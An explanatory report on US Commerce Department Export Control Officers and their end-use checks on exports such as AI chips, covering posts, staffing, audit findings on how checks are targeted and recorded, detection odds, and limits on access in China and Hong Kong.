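# US Export Control Officers and End-Use Checks on AI Chips

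## Who the officers are, where they are posted and what they check

Export Control Officers are American law-enforcement agents who work from US embassies and consulates and visit foreign companies that buy controlled American goods. They work for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. On these visits, which BIS calls end-use checks, officers check whether a buyer is a genuine business, or whether delivered goods are still there and being used as the buyer declared. The goods range from rifles to semiconductors, including the advanced chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Most of those chips are shipped inside AI servers, computers that each hold several graphics processing units (GPUs).

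### Why goods need checking after they have left

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign party. Whether an exporter needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Many exports don't need one, either because no control applies to that item and destination or because the regulations contain an exception. *Export Controls* (2025), a review of staffing at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) by Congress's auditing arm, the Government Accountability Office, describes the procedure for exports that need a license. The exporter applies to BIS, and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approving the application, denying it or sending it back. An approval may carry conditions. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, according to its *Annual Report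 to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

Much of the information BIS has at that stage comes from written statements by the exporter and the buyer about who will use the goods and where. Once the shipment has left an American port, nothing physically stops a reseller from passing it to somebody else. Diversion is the movement of exported goods to a user, place or purpose other than the one declared or permitted. In 2023 a gun legally exported from the United States under a Commerce license for Peru was linked to the assassination of an Ecuadorian presidential candidate, as GAO noted in a separate audit of firearms exports, also titled *Export Controls* (2025). The sums are far larger with AI chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China through front companies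 in Southeast Asia.

US export law still applies to goods after they leave the United States. It covers re-export to a third country and, in some cases, transfers between companies within the same country. Customs inspectors in the United States can't observe either, so BIS sends officers abroad to check.

The officers make two kinds of check. A pre-license check, made before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on a license application, tests whether the buyer is genuine and reliable. A post-shipment verification, made after delivery, confirms where the goods are and how the buyer is using them. Post-shipment verifications also cover goods exported without a license, according to the BIS page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. Either kind of check may concern any party to the deal, including a freight forwarder or another middleman. GAO points out that a visit to a middleman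 might show that it passed the goods on properly but not where they ended up.

### Agents with two superiors

BIS's enforcement side has three offices, including the Office of Export Enforcement and the Office of Enforcement Analysis. The Office of Export Enforcement employs special agents, criminal investigators who work from field offices across the United States and build cases for prosecutors. The Office of Enforcement Analysis manages the end-use checks. Its export compliance specialists, analysts in the United States, choose which shipments to check, notify the officer abroad and record the results. Two audits by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General describe this division of labor: *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), published in May on exports to Russia and Belarus, and *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts*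 (2026), published in June on China.

Export Control Officers are special agents, like the investigators of the Office of Export Enforcement, but analysts in the Office of Enforcement Analysis request most of their visits. BIS usually recruits officers from its own agents, though it occasionally hires from other agencies.

BIS has no diplomatic service, so it details its officers to the International Trade Administration (ITA), the Commerce agency that promotes American exports. They join ITA's Foreign Commercial Service under limited appointments. A May 2026 vacancy notice, ITA's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026), lists the post's two superiors as the senior commercial officer at the embassy and the director of BIS's Export Control Officer program, who directs the work and reviews performance. A first tour lasts two years, with extensions possible up to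 five.

Besides carrying out checks, officers investigate suspected violations, brief embassy staff, train local companies and help the host government develop its own export controls, according to the same notice. The four serving officers GAO interviewed all described relations with foreign governments and running events as primary functions. When they started, none of the four had overlapped with a predecessor for training in the region, and the handbook and procedures BIS gave them dated from 2016. BIS officials responded that the officers' earlier careers generally equipped them for the role. That is plausible for a former BIS agent who knows the regulations, but less so for the occasional recruit from elsewhere.

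### The posts

In February 2013, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer Program (ECO Program)* page listed officers in Abu Dhabi, Beijing, Hong Kong and other posts, with responsibilities extending to 29 countries. The current page lists eleven officer positions and an export control analyst in Ottawa. For most posts, it also names the countries whose trade controls the office offers information about.

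| Post | Officers | Countries on which the post offers information |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Hong Kong | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Singapore | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| Dubai | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| New Delhi | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Frankfurt | 2 | EU member states, Switzerland |
| Istanbul | 1 | Turkey |
| Helsinki | 1 | None listed |
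| Taipei | 1 | None listed |

The right-hand column is a guide for exporters and doesn't reliably show which officer inspects which country. Hong Kong's entry still includes Taiwan, although Taipei now has its own officer. Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and Saudi Arabia aren't listed under any post, but the officers in Singapore and Dubai may well cover some of them. The table does show how few officers are posted along the routes that matter most for AI chips, with one each in Singapore, Dubai and Hong Kong. The two officers in Beijing have to arrange their visits through China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM).

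GAO found that, as of October 2024, most of Africa and the Western Hemisphere lay outside any officer's area of responsibility. BIS appears to be trying to close some of these gaps, since it sought officers for Panama City, Johannesburg, Riyadh, Seoul and Paris in the May 2026 vacancy notice.

### Staffing and money

Official figures do not agree on how many officers there are now. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its Inspector General in March 2026 that it had 11 officers and one analyst in 10 locations during the audited period, fiscal 2022 and 2023, and that three of those locations opened in 2022. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* put the total at 12 officers in the same 10 cities, evidently counting the analyst in Ottawa. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the next budget would raise the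 number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

Kessler did not break down the 25. It most likely counts positions funded for fiscal 2026, many of them still empty. The increase of 40 matches the number of additional Export Control Officers in the fiscal 2027 request, and only weeks before he spoke, Commerce had been advertising five postings, none of them on BIS's list of current posts. If the 25 does include empty positions, eleven is still the better figure for officers at work in fiscal 2025, and 25 is closer to the number BIS will have once it fills the new positions.

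The new positions would fit with money that Congress has recently provided. The Inspector General's May audit refers to additional funding specifically for hiring Export Control Officers, to cover gaps in key locations, but gives no amount. The wider budget is easier to trace:

- For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $303 million for the whole of BIS, including 18 more officers overseas. Congress provided $235 million, which was $44 million more than the year before, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*.
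- For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked for $450 million and 40 more officers, as the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* reports. Enforcement alone would grow from $122 million to $301 million, and from 299 positions to 669, by Kessler's figures.

The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* lists more money for BIS among its measures to safeguard American technology. But Congress gave BIS less than it asked for in fiscal 2026, so the figure of 65 is a goal for now.

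A separate bill, H.R. 4505, would write the program into law and require at least 20 officers, nearly double the fiscal 2025 staff. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it would also create a program director, who would work with the Secretary of State to place officers so that they cover every region of the world. If BIS fills 25 officer positions, it will exceed the 20-officer minimum without the bill, but a legal minimum would still protect the posts from later budget cuts.

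### How many checks, and how many each

According to its annual report, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from over 1,440 in 60 countries the year before. The number of checks rose by more than a quarter, but the overseas staff did not grow in proportion.

Officers made about 88% of the fiscal 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. That averages about 147 for each of the eleven officers, or close to three every working week, on top of investigations, travel and liaison work. The real distribution is surely uneven, since an officer who can drive to a dozen companies in one city will make more visits than one who has to fly to each. With 25 officers, the same number of checks would average about 65 each, so BIS could make more visits or longer ones.

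Of the 1,840 checks, 54 were pre-license checks and 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. There were about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so 54 pre-license checks would cover fewer than two applications in a thousand, even if each concerned a different one. BIS therefore decides nearly all license applications without anyone visiting the buyer first.

Goods that need no license normally get no pre-license check, because a license application gives BIS both the reason and the time to make one. An officer can visit only after delivery, and only if an analyst has picked that shipment out of the export records. For an AI server sold to a company in a country where no license is required, a post-shipment verification is the only end-use check available, and a dishonest buyer may have moved the server by then.

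### Who makes the other checks

The remaining 12% came to about 220 checks in fiscal 2025. The Sentinel program handles most of this work outside the officers' regions by sending pairs of special agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers. GAO described the program's limits. A trip lasts about two weeks, and the agents have to schedule their visits weeks ahead. BIS guidance allows only 14 days for a pre-license check, so Sentinel teams rarely make one. Trips generally take place between May and September, if BIS has its annual appropriation by then and has set aside enough for travel. Although the agents know how to investigate, they probably do not know the local market.

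BIS asks a diplomat to do the check when neither an Export Control Officer nor a Sentinel team is available. The diplomat is usually one of ITA's Foreign Commercial Service Officers and sometimes a State Department officer. BIS officials told GAO that they ask for this as a "favor", without a written agreement. Diplomats did about 7% of checks on firearms and related items in fiscal 2021 to 2023, while Sentinel teams did 38% and Export Control Officers 55%. These shares do not apply to other goods, because so many firearms go to regions without an Export Control Officer.

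GAO's main objection concerned the trade-promotion staff. A Foreign Commercial Service Officer's job is to find foreign customers for American companies. An officer who has introduced a manufacturer to a distributor may later have to judge whether that distributor is fit to receive the goods, and an adverse finding would undo the sale. GAO found 14 firearms-related checks by ITA officers in the three years. In 11 of them, the person who made or helped with the check also had to recruit foreign buyers for a large American gun trade show. Twice, the officer signed up the company for the show while completing the check on it. The number of cases is small, and GAO did not show that any of the findings was wrong. But most of the checks were pre-license checks, where a favorable result can release the shipment.

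GAO also saw a conflict when Export Control Officers help ITA organize or accompany trade delegations, because they may later have to inspect the delegations' members. Commerce agreed that trade-promotion staff who make checks may have conflicting duties, but denied that officers who help with trade promotion do. It promised guidance for both groups anyway. In April 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open, with no update from Commerce. In May 2026 Commerce published a vacancy notice for an Export Control Officer whose duties included supporting trade fairs and trade missions, where they relate to export controls and in coordination with BIS headquarters.

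## How a check runs, and how likely it is to find a violation

An end-use check begins and ends with an export compliance specialist in the United States, no matter who makes the visit. The fullest public account of the process is the May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, which examined checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 on goods at risk of reaching Russia or Belarus. The five steps it describes are BIS's general procedure, so they also apply to AI chips.

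| Step | Who acts | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Specialist; a supervisor approves | Shipping and license records, intelligence reports | An approved check |
| Scheduling | Specialist and Export Control Officer | The approved check | Notice to the company or its government, and a date |
| Inspection | Officer, or agents on a Sentinel trip | Shipping documents from the exporter | Trip report, evidence and a recommended rating |
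| Documentation | Specialist; a supervisor decides | Trip report and evidence | A final rating and a closed file |
| Reporting | Specialist | Any rating other than favorable | Watch-list entry, investigative lead or nomination to the Unverified List |

If the specialist forgets a step, only the supervisor is likely to notice.

### Targeting

Each year BIS issues internal guidelines on which shipments to treat as high-risk. A specialist searches pending license applications for candidates for pre-license checks, and past licenses and exporters' electronic declarations for candidates for post-shipment verifications. The specialist then asks the exporter or freight forwarder for paperwork, and generally requests a visit only if the paperwork leaves questions unanswered. This account comes from an earlier audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *Lack of Defined Processes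 and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020).

The 2026 audit included interviews with the eight specialists who had selected the Russia-related checks. Most did not know the guidelines or did not use them. One searched shipments from the previous 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. None did a risk assessment for their area. Some variation is reasonable, since a specialist covering Turkey faces different smuggling routes from one covering Hong Kong. But the specialists kept no record of why they chose one shipment over another, so nobody can tell whether the differences came from judgment or habit.

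Old shipments make poor targets because the goods have had years to move and the government generally has only five years to bring a case. If a specialist picks a five-year-old export, the check may uncover a violation that is too old to prosecute, unless the buyer moved the goods more recently.

Specialists searched by hand, running queries on millions of shipping records, copying the results into spreadsheets and looking for anything odd. Their software could not rank shipments by warning signs or transfer a chosen shipment into the system where BIS tracks its checks, so specialists had to retype the details. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to query certain export systems, and instead reviewed spreadsheets of data that more experienced colleagues had pulled. A senior BIS official compared the job to "finding a needle in a haystack". Specialists learned of rule changes, including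 the October 2022 controls on advanced AI chips, by email.

BIS had known about much of this for years. The 2020 audit also found that specialists used different methods, and that the shipments they searched went back anywhere from one month to three years. BIS agreed then to write standard procedures, but its guides covered only data entry. In March 2026 it again agreed to write procedures, and said it was already working on automated tools, subject to funding.

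Automation alone may not find many violations. In 2020 the auditors compared the names on three BIS lists of restricted or suspect parties with the export records and found more than 1,300 possible matches. BIS reviewed 40 of them. In 39 the address was different, and the other was a potential violation that BIS had already identified. A different address usually means a different company with a similar name, though a listed company could also have moved. Software that matches only names would give specialists a long list of mostly false alarms.

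### Scheduling and inspection

After a supervisor approves a check, the specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and the officer arranges the visit with them and the US embassy. A dishonest buyer who learns of the visit in advance can prepare for it.

Specialists also try to get documents from the exporter for the officer to use on site. These include the license and its conditions, the invoice, the air waybill or bill of lading, and a description or photograph of the product. BIS does not require specialists to obtain them, although an officer without them has little to compare the goods against. At the site, the officer looks for the goods, asks how the buyer is using them and collects evidence, then writes a trip report recommending one of three ratings:

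- **Favorable:** the buyer is using the goods in line with the license and the regulations. No follow-up is necessary.
- **Unfavorable:** there are signs of a violation, such as unauthorized use or diversion. The specialist must put the party on BIS's internal watch list and open an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry that may become a criminal or administrative case.
- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate, or because the officer could not find it or establish what had happened to the goods. The specialist must put the party on the watch list and may nominate it to the public Unverified List.

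The auditors reported no separate findings on scheduling or inspection. They worked from records and interviews, which are good evidence of how BIS manages its checks but provide little evidence of how often a competent officer would detect a deception.

### Documentation

The specialist has five days after the check to enter the result, a recommended rating and any follow-up needed. The supervisor then decides the final rating and closes the file.

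The system lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed. Specialists later produced additional documents for 79 of the 111. For seven checks they could find nothing, not even the trip report. Records were missing partly because the guidelines explicitly required only a summary of the trip. Specialists kept invoices, emails and sales contracts elsewhere, and sometimes left photographs or shipping documents out of what they sent the supervisor.

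The auditors' sample of 157 checks included all 132 that BIS had rated unfavorable or unverified, plus 25 favorable ones that the auditors chose. It is therefore not representative, and the missing share of 71% can't be applied to all of BIS's checks. That share is arguably more worrying because the sample is mostly unfavorable or unverified checks, and an unfavorable rating may have to support an investigation. A supervisor who has only the officer's summary also can't test a favorable rating.

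The 2020 audit had also found that 1,440 of the 3,106 checks completed in fiscal 2015 to 2017 were recorded as opening and closing on the same day, so BIS could not tell from its records how long a check took. Another 27 checks had results but no final rating. Two of those, for goods exported in 2010 and 2011, had been open since fiscal 2012.

### Reporting and follow-up

Of the 38 unfavorable checks in the 2026 audit, seven had no investigative lead and no linked BIS investigation, even though an officer had seen signs of a violation. BIS officials agreed that specialists should have opened a lead in each case.

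The record on unverified checks was worse. BIS told the auditors that specialists should add a party to the watch list within days of closing the check. They did so promptly in only 26 of 94 cases. In 23 cases they took more than a year, and the longest delay was 706 days. They never added 15 parties, and added 19 others only after the auditors asked about them. BIS blamed the workload at the height of the new Russia sanctions.

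Even a prompt entry on the watch list has limited effect. A listed party gets extra screening when its name appears in a license application, so the list does little about goods that need no license. The Unverified List partly addresses such goods. According to a BIS rule in the Federal Register (2024), exporters cannot use license exceptions to supply a party on that list, and they must obtain a signed statement from the party before sending it goods that need no license. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the signer agrees, among other things, to provide copies of export records. BIS can add a party to the Unverified List when it cannot complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control. BIS uses this list when it has too little evidence for the Entity List, whose members can receive controlled goods only under a license that BIS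 often refuses.

BIS seldom took this step in the period the auditors examined. None of the 29 unverified checks from fiscal 2022 led to a listing, and only eight of the 65 from fiscal 2023 did. Nomination is optional, so a low number does not in itself breach the guidelines. But specialists conceded that they should have nominated the parties in 19 more cases. In one, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong had not answered the request for a check and had no premises there. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors attributed this to staff turnover.

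### What the results show

Officers made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in the two years. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

In its reply to the auditors, BIS said that almost 20% of these checks were "non-favorable" and called this proof that checks work. The figure is correct (132 of 676, or 19.5%), but officers could not complete most of the 132 checks. Only 38 of the 676, or 5.6%, turned up signs of a violation. An incomplete check doesn't detect a diversion, but it can still be useful, because a company that refuses to let officers in may have something to hide and BIS can restrict what it receives.

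The share of checks with unfavorable results rose from two of 174 in fiscal 2022 to 36 of 502 in fiscal 2023. Specialists may have become better at choosing targets. There may also have been more to find, because BIS imposed its strict controls only in February 2022, almost five months into fiscal 2022.

These figures don't show what share of all exports are diverted, because specialists choose shipments that look suspicious, and the violation rate among those should be higher than among exports in general. Officers can also be fooled, so the 544 favorable results may include diversions they missed. BIS could measure how much the targeting adds by also checking a random sample of controlled shipments and comparing the two violation rates. The auditors concluded that BIS has no real ability to measure how much its checks improve compliance.

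The State Department runs a similar program, Blue Lantern, for exports of military equipment. It rated 27% of the cases it closed in fiscal 2025 unfavorable, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. That rate is more comparable to BIS's 19.5% than to its 5.6%, because the State Department counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavorable. Refusals were the most common cause of unfavorable ratings, with 55 cases, most of which BIS would rate unverified. Even the comparison with 19.5% is imperfect, because the two programs inspect different goods and buyers.

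BIS has published no newer comparable figure. The summary of enforcement in its annual report for fiscal 2025 gives the number of checks but not their ratings. A 2025 law also requires BIS to report to Congress each year on end-use checks involving parties on the Entity List and the Military End User List, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. Those reports could fill part of the gap if they include results and Congress publishes them.

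### The dispute over coverage

The auditors stressed that BIS checks less than 1% of the items exported each year, which they considered too few to assure that checks reduce the threat. The share of all exports checked is far below 1%. A 2023 Census Bureau notice in the Federal Register put electronic export filings at about 17 million a year. BIS completed 1,509 checks in fiscal 2023, or roughly one for every 11,300 filings.

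BIS objected to the comparison. It said that the vast majority of US exports fell outside its jurisdiction, that many others, such as farm goods, posed no security risk, and that not every export raised concerns about Russia. It also blamed limited staff and travel money.

Measuring BIS's checks against all exports is misleading, more because many exports carry little risk than because some fall outside its jurisdiction. Most items under Commerce's jurisdiction belong to a residual category called EAR99 and generally need no license, as the auditors explained in 2020. BIS therefore probably has jurisdiction over a great deal of ordinary trade, such as soybeans, that it has no reason to inspect. The State Department uses a narrower denominator for Blue Lantern. GAO reported in 2023 that the department had started checks on 281 of 19,125 export authorizations and requests in fiscal 2021, about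 1.5%. BIS could not use the same measure, because many of the goods that concern it are exported without a license. It would have to count high-risk shipments instead, and that count would change with the rules. For example, many of the goods that BIS barred from Russia in 2022 had not been controlled before.

The auditors recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check to keep the risk acceptable. BIS refused, arguing that the number depends on the administration's priorities and on officers' access to sites, and that an arbitrary target would pressure staff to rush visits.

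In response, the auditors pointed out that BIS already sets targets for checks and that Congress had just funded more officers. They said scarce staff are a reason to choose shipments more systematically, and asked BIS to reconsider.

The existing targets do not settle the argument for either side. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Performance Report* (2024) gives a goal of 1,020 checks for fiscal 2023 and 1,275, or 25% more, for each of the next two years. But BIS completed 1,509 checks in fiscal 2023, more than any of these targets. Targets this low are unlikely to make anyone rush, and they have no evident link to the number of risky shipments.

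BIS has a stronger case that it lacks money. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that BIS lacked the funds to do enough checks, including in countries through which semiconductors were reaching Russia. But GAO found in 2025 that BIS had no long-term workforce plan, and BIS probably couldn't write a convincing one without estimating how many checks it needs to do.

### The odds of catching a buyer

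A hypothetical example shows how much coverage matters. Suppose a buyer diverts *n* shipments. Officers check a share *p* of the buyer's shipments, and each check on a diverted shipment exposes the diversion with probability *d*. The chance that officers both check a given diverted shipment and expose it is *p* times *d*, so the shipment escapes with probability 1 − pd. If the checks are independent of one another, all *n* shipments escape with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is therefore:

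1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

For a buyer who diverts 200 shipments, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a check exposes diversion (*d*) | 0.01% of shipments checked | 0.1% checked | 1% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nobody has measured *d*, so its values here are invented. The lowest value of *p* is close to BIS's actual ratio of checks to all export filings. At that rate, about 98% of buyers with 200 diverted shipments would never have any of them checked.

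BIS is in effect arguing that *p* is much higher for the exports that matter, and it could be right. Its 1,509 checks would cover 1% of the filings worth checking if there were only about 150,000 of those a year, which is under 1% of all filings. But BIS gave the auditors no such estimate, and it refused to make the assessment that would naturally have included one.

Extra checks achieve nothing if a buyer can always satisfy the officer, for instance by keeping the goods on display until the visit is over and then moving them. In that case *d* is zero, as in the bottom row of the table. BIS's worry about rushed visits also fits the formula. If officers doubled the number of checks but became half as likely to notice a diversion at each one, the chance of catching the buyer would stay the same.

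Assuming that checks are independent overstates BIS's chance of catching a diverter, because a trick that fools an officer once will probably work again at the same company. Suppose that half of diverters can fool every officer and the other half can fool none. The average *d* is still 50%, but with 1% of shipments checked, the chance of catching a diverter picked at random falls from 63% to about 43%. Good targeting increases the chance by raising *p* for suspicious buyers well above the average. It is impossible to calculate from BIS's files how much its targeting raises *p*, since the specialists did not record how they made their choices.

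## Checks inside mainland China and Hong Kong

An Export Control Officer who wants to visit a company in mainland China needs the consent of China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), even if the company agrees to the visit. BIS's agents can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, but they have no such powers abroad and depend on the company to let them in.

China's current rules took effect in December 2024. Under Article 38, a Chinese person or organization that receives a foreign government's request for an export-control visit must report it to MOFCOM immediately, according to CSET's translation, *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024). The recipient must not accept the visit, or commit to accepting it, until the ministry consents. A company that disobeys risks fines and suspension of its business, according to Covington's *China Promulgates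 New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (2024). MOFCOM first announced the requirement in autumn 2007, so the regulation mainly gave an existing practice more legal force.

China claims a similar power over its own exports. The same regulation lets MOFCOM verify how foreign buyers use Chinese dual-use goods and put buyers that don't cooperate on a watch list, which Covington compares to the American Unverified List.

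### The 2004 understanding

Before 2004 China restricted the number of checks and the goods they could cover. In 2002 about 700 American checks were outstanding there, and officers had made none on semiconductor manufacturing equipment. In February 2003, in the first known check on this equipment, Commerce and Defense Department engineers with a day's training found that a company had complied with its license. The restrictions mattered because China received 2,644 licenses in fiscal years 2000 to 2002, more than any other country that GAO classed as a country of concern.

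In April 2004, China's vice minister of commerce and the head of BIS exchanged letters setting out an understanding on end-use visits. BIS described the exchange in a proposed rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006). The understanding covers pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications, and it increased the number of checks China would allow. Darryl Jackson, then BIS's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a congressional commission in 2006 that the understanding had cleared the backlog.

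Commerce told GAO in 2008 that the details of the inspection mechanism were classified. Those details would include any deadline for MOFCOM's answer and any rules on who attends a visit or which parts of a site the officer may see. The understanding is publicly known, however, to require an End-User Statement for the shipment.

An End-User Statement is a MOFCOM document on who will use an imported item and for what. The Chinese buyer applies for it. Under the 2024 regulation, the buyer must keep the commitments it makes and accept MOFCOM's own inspections. The American exporter then needs the statement to support its license application. In its 2007 final rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls*, BIS explained that exporters need the statement because China had decided to require it for end-use checks.

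BIS therefore had to require end-user statements for more exports before it could check more kinds of goods. Until 2007 it required them only for goods controlled for national security reasons. The final rule extended the requirement to every item on the control list that needs a license for China, usually if the transaction exceeds $50,000. Officers could then ask about other goods, such as chemicals that BIS controls because of weapons proliferation.

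Exporters complained that MOFCOM was slow and had too few staff to handle more requests. BIS had first proposed a threshold of $5,000 but chose $50,000 to keep the number of statements near the 500 to 600 that exporters were already obtaining each year. It made an exception for certain sensitive cameras because nearly all sales of them fell below $50,000 and would not have been checked.

Under this arrangement, MOFCOM can prevent a visit by withholding the statement or refusing the request. The arrangement also works badly for goods that need no license, as BIS found with its Validated End-User program. From 2007 the program let pre-screened companies in China receive some controlled goods without individual licenses if they agreed to on-site reviews by American officials. BIS approved the first five companies before settling the terms of those reviews with MOFCOM, which wanted BIS to follow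 the 2004 understanding or negotiate a new agreement. So in April 2008 BIS asked the companies to obtain End-User Statements voluntarily, although the program was meant to save them paperwork.

By September 2008 BIS had requested one review, and the two sides had postponed it. GAO recommended suspending the program until they reached an agreement. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding already provided a framework for all its inspections in China. Commerce may have been right about the framework, but the companies' promises to admit inspectors still depended on MOFCOM. Chips smuggled into the mainland are even harder to check, because nobody asks MOFCOM for a statement about them. BIS could still request a visit, but the 2004 understanding would probably give it little support.

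### Hong Kong

Hong Kong has its own trade authorities, which imposed none of these conditions when GAO met them in September 2003. Commerce didn't have to tell them about a planned check, and its agents could check whatever goods they wanted. BIS was then preparing to post an officer in Hong Kong.

This evidence is more than 20 years old, and Beijing has since tightened its political control over Hong Kong. The 2024 regulation doesn't make it entirely clear whether a Hong Kong company needs MOFCOM's consent. Its export rules treat Hong Kong as outside the mainland, according to a translator's note by CSET, but Article 38 applies to citizens and organizations of the People's Republic without specifying a location. American export rules now treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a server may need the same license for either destination even if an officer can inspect it more easily in Hong Kong.

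Checks can be poorly targeted even where access is easier. In March 2006 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Dual-Use Export Controls for China Need to Be Strengthened* criticized BIS's choice of targets in Hong Kong. BIS was checking goods that companies could re-export to the mainland without a license, which left fewer checks for goods that needed one. If an officer finds that goods needing no license have gone to the mainland, there may be no violation to pursue. The report blamed inadequate research before the visits and poor sharing of intelligence within BIS.

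### The blocked years and the October 2022 policy

The improvement after 2004 did not last. A BIS official later said that China had allowed no end-use check for more than two years before October 2022. China's Covid restrictions covered most of that period and would have made visits difficult anyway.

Until then a refusal had no fixed consequence for the company concerned. BIS could add it to the Unverified List, but had no timetable for doing so. On October 7, 2022, the day BIS issued its controls on advanced AI chips, its enforcement chief, Matthew Axelrod, announced a policy with two stages:

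1. BIS requests a check. If the host government prevents it for 60 days, BIS begins the process of adding the company to the Unverified List.
2. If the government is still preventing the check 60 days after that listing, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the stricter Entity List.

A company can reach the end of the second period in just over four months without any evidence that it misused American goods. This is harsh on an honest company, which can't legally admit the officer without MOFCOM's permission. But BIS can't penalize the ministry itself, and a company about to lose its American suppliers has a strong reason to press the ministry to consent. BIS also can't tell which companies are honest without visiting them.

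Yangtze Memory Technologies Corp (YMTC), a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, was the best-known company affected. BIS put it on the Unverified List on the day of the announcement, along with 30 other Chinese parties. The 60 days ended on December 6, and on December 15 BIS announced that YMTC would move to the Entity List. The timing fits the policy, but the reason BIS gave was the risk that YMTC would divert American technology to Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese companies already on the Entity List. YMTC is therefore a weak example of a company listed purely because its government blocked a check.

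The companies that officers were able to visit are better evidence that the policy worked. In the same December announcement, BIS removed about 25 Chinese parties from the Unverified List after satisfactory checks. It completed over 130 checks within about a year of the new policy. China lifted most of its Covid restrictions that winter, which must have helped. But officers had probably made most of the visits that led to the December removals before the restrictions were lifted, so the threat of listing seems to have helped too.

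It is unclear how often MOFCOM has consented in 2025 and 2026. The legal requirement for consent is firmer than it was in 2022, and if relations worsen, MOFCOM could stop the visits again without changing any law.

### Counting the checks

In its June 2026 audit, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General counted 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years. The last column below shows the number of exports per verification.

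| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

Even in fiscal 2023, the best of the five years, coverage was only moderately better than BIS's worldwide average of about one check for every 11,300 export filings. BIS's objection to such ratios applies here too, but one might still have expected coverage to be much better than average in the country that its strictest chip controls target.

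The BIS official's claim that China was allowing no checks in fiscal 2021 and 2022 is compatible with the auditors' count of 146 verifications in those years. The auditors counted checks that BIS had approved, whether or not anyone had made the visit, and they combined Hong Kong with the mainland. Some of the 146 were probably visits in Hong Kong. Others may have been mainland checks that officers made after October 2022, or that BIS closed as unverified because nobody could get in. The audit has no separate figures for the mainland, so it can't be used to confirm the official's claim.

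Subtracting the 130 or so checks in the year after October 2022 from the 238 verifications approved in fiscal 2023 wouldn't give the number for Hong Kong, because the 130 may include pre-license checks, which the audit left out, and visits that BIS had approved in earlier years.

### Failures in Washington

The auditors found 99 of the 642 verifications still open in BIS's tracking system. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, which concerned goods worth $1,750,091, enough to buy only a few high-end AI servers. Seven of the 23 accounted for about four-fifths of that value. The auditors removed sensitive details from the public version at BIS's request, so it doesn't identify the goods or show whether they included AI chips.

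In most of the other 76 cases, an officer had made the visit, but the export compliance specialist in the United States hadn't rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows 10 days for this after a favorable result and five after any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, including eight for more than two. Because of the delays, specialists failed to open investigative leads in five cases and left Chinese parties off the watch list in 13.

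BIS's managers didn't know about any of this until the auditors asked. The tracking system couldn't alert them to an overdue check, so a supervisor had to open each record individually. BIS had no plans to add alerts because it intended to replace the system. It flagged the buyers in the 23 missed cases for extra scrutiny before they received further American exports.

Beijing can't be responsible for a file that sat unrated in the United States after an officer had made the visit. Most of the 23 missed checks were probably also failures in Washington, though MOFCOM could have refused some of them. The auditors blamed weak oversight and recommended, among other things, that supervisors confirm that specialists had notified the officer to make the visit. BIS had good reason to mention Chinese obstruction in its published reply but did not.

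China's actions between 2020 and 2022 were probably a bigger obstacle to checks on the mainland, but they hardly appear in the audit's figures. A blocked check that BIS correctly closed as unverified would not be among the 99 open files. Specialists may also have requested fewer visits when they expected a refusal, which could help explain why approvals fell to 62 in fiscal 2022. Better supervision would fix the overdue files but would not give officers access to Chinese companies.

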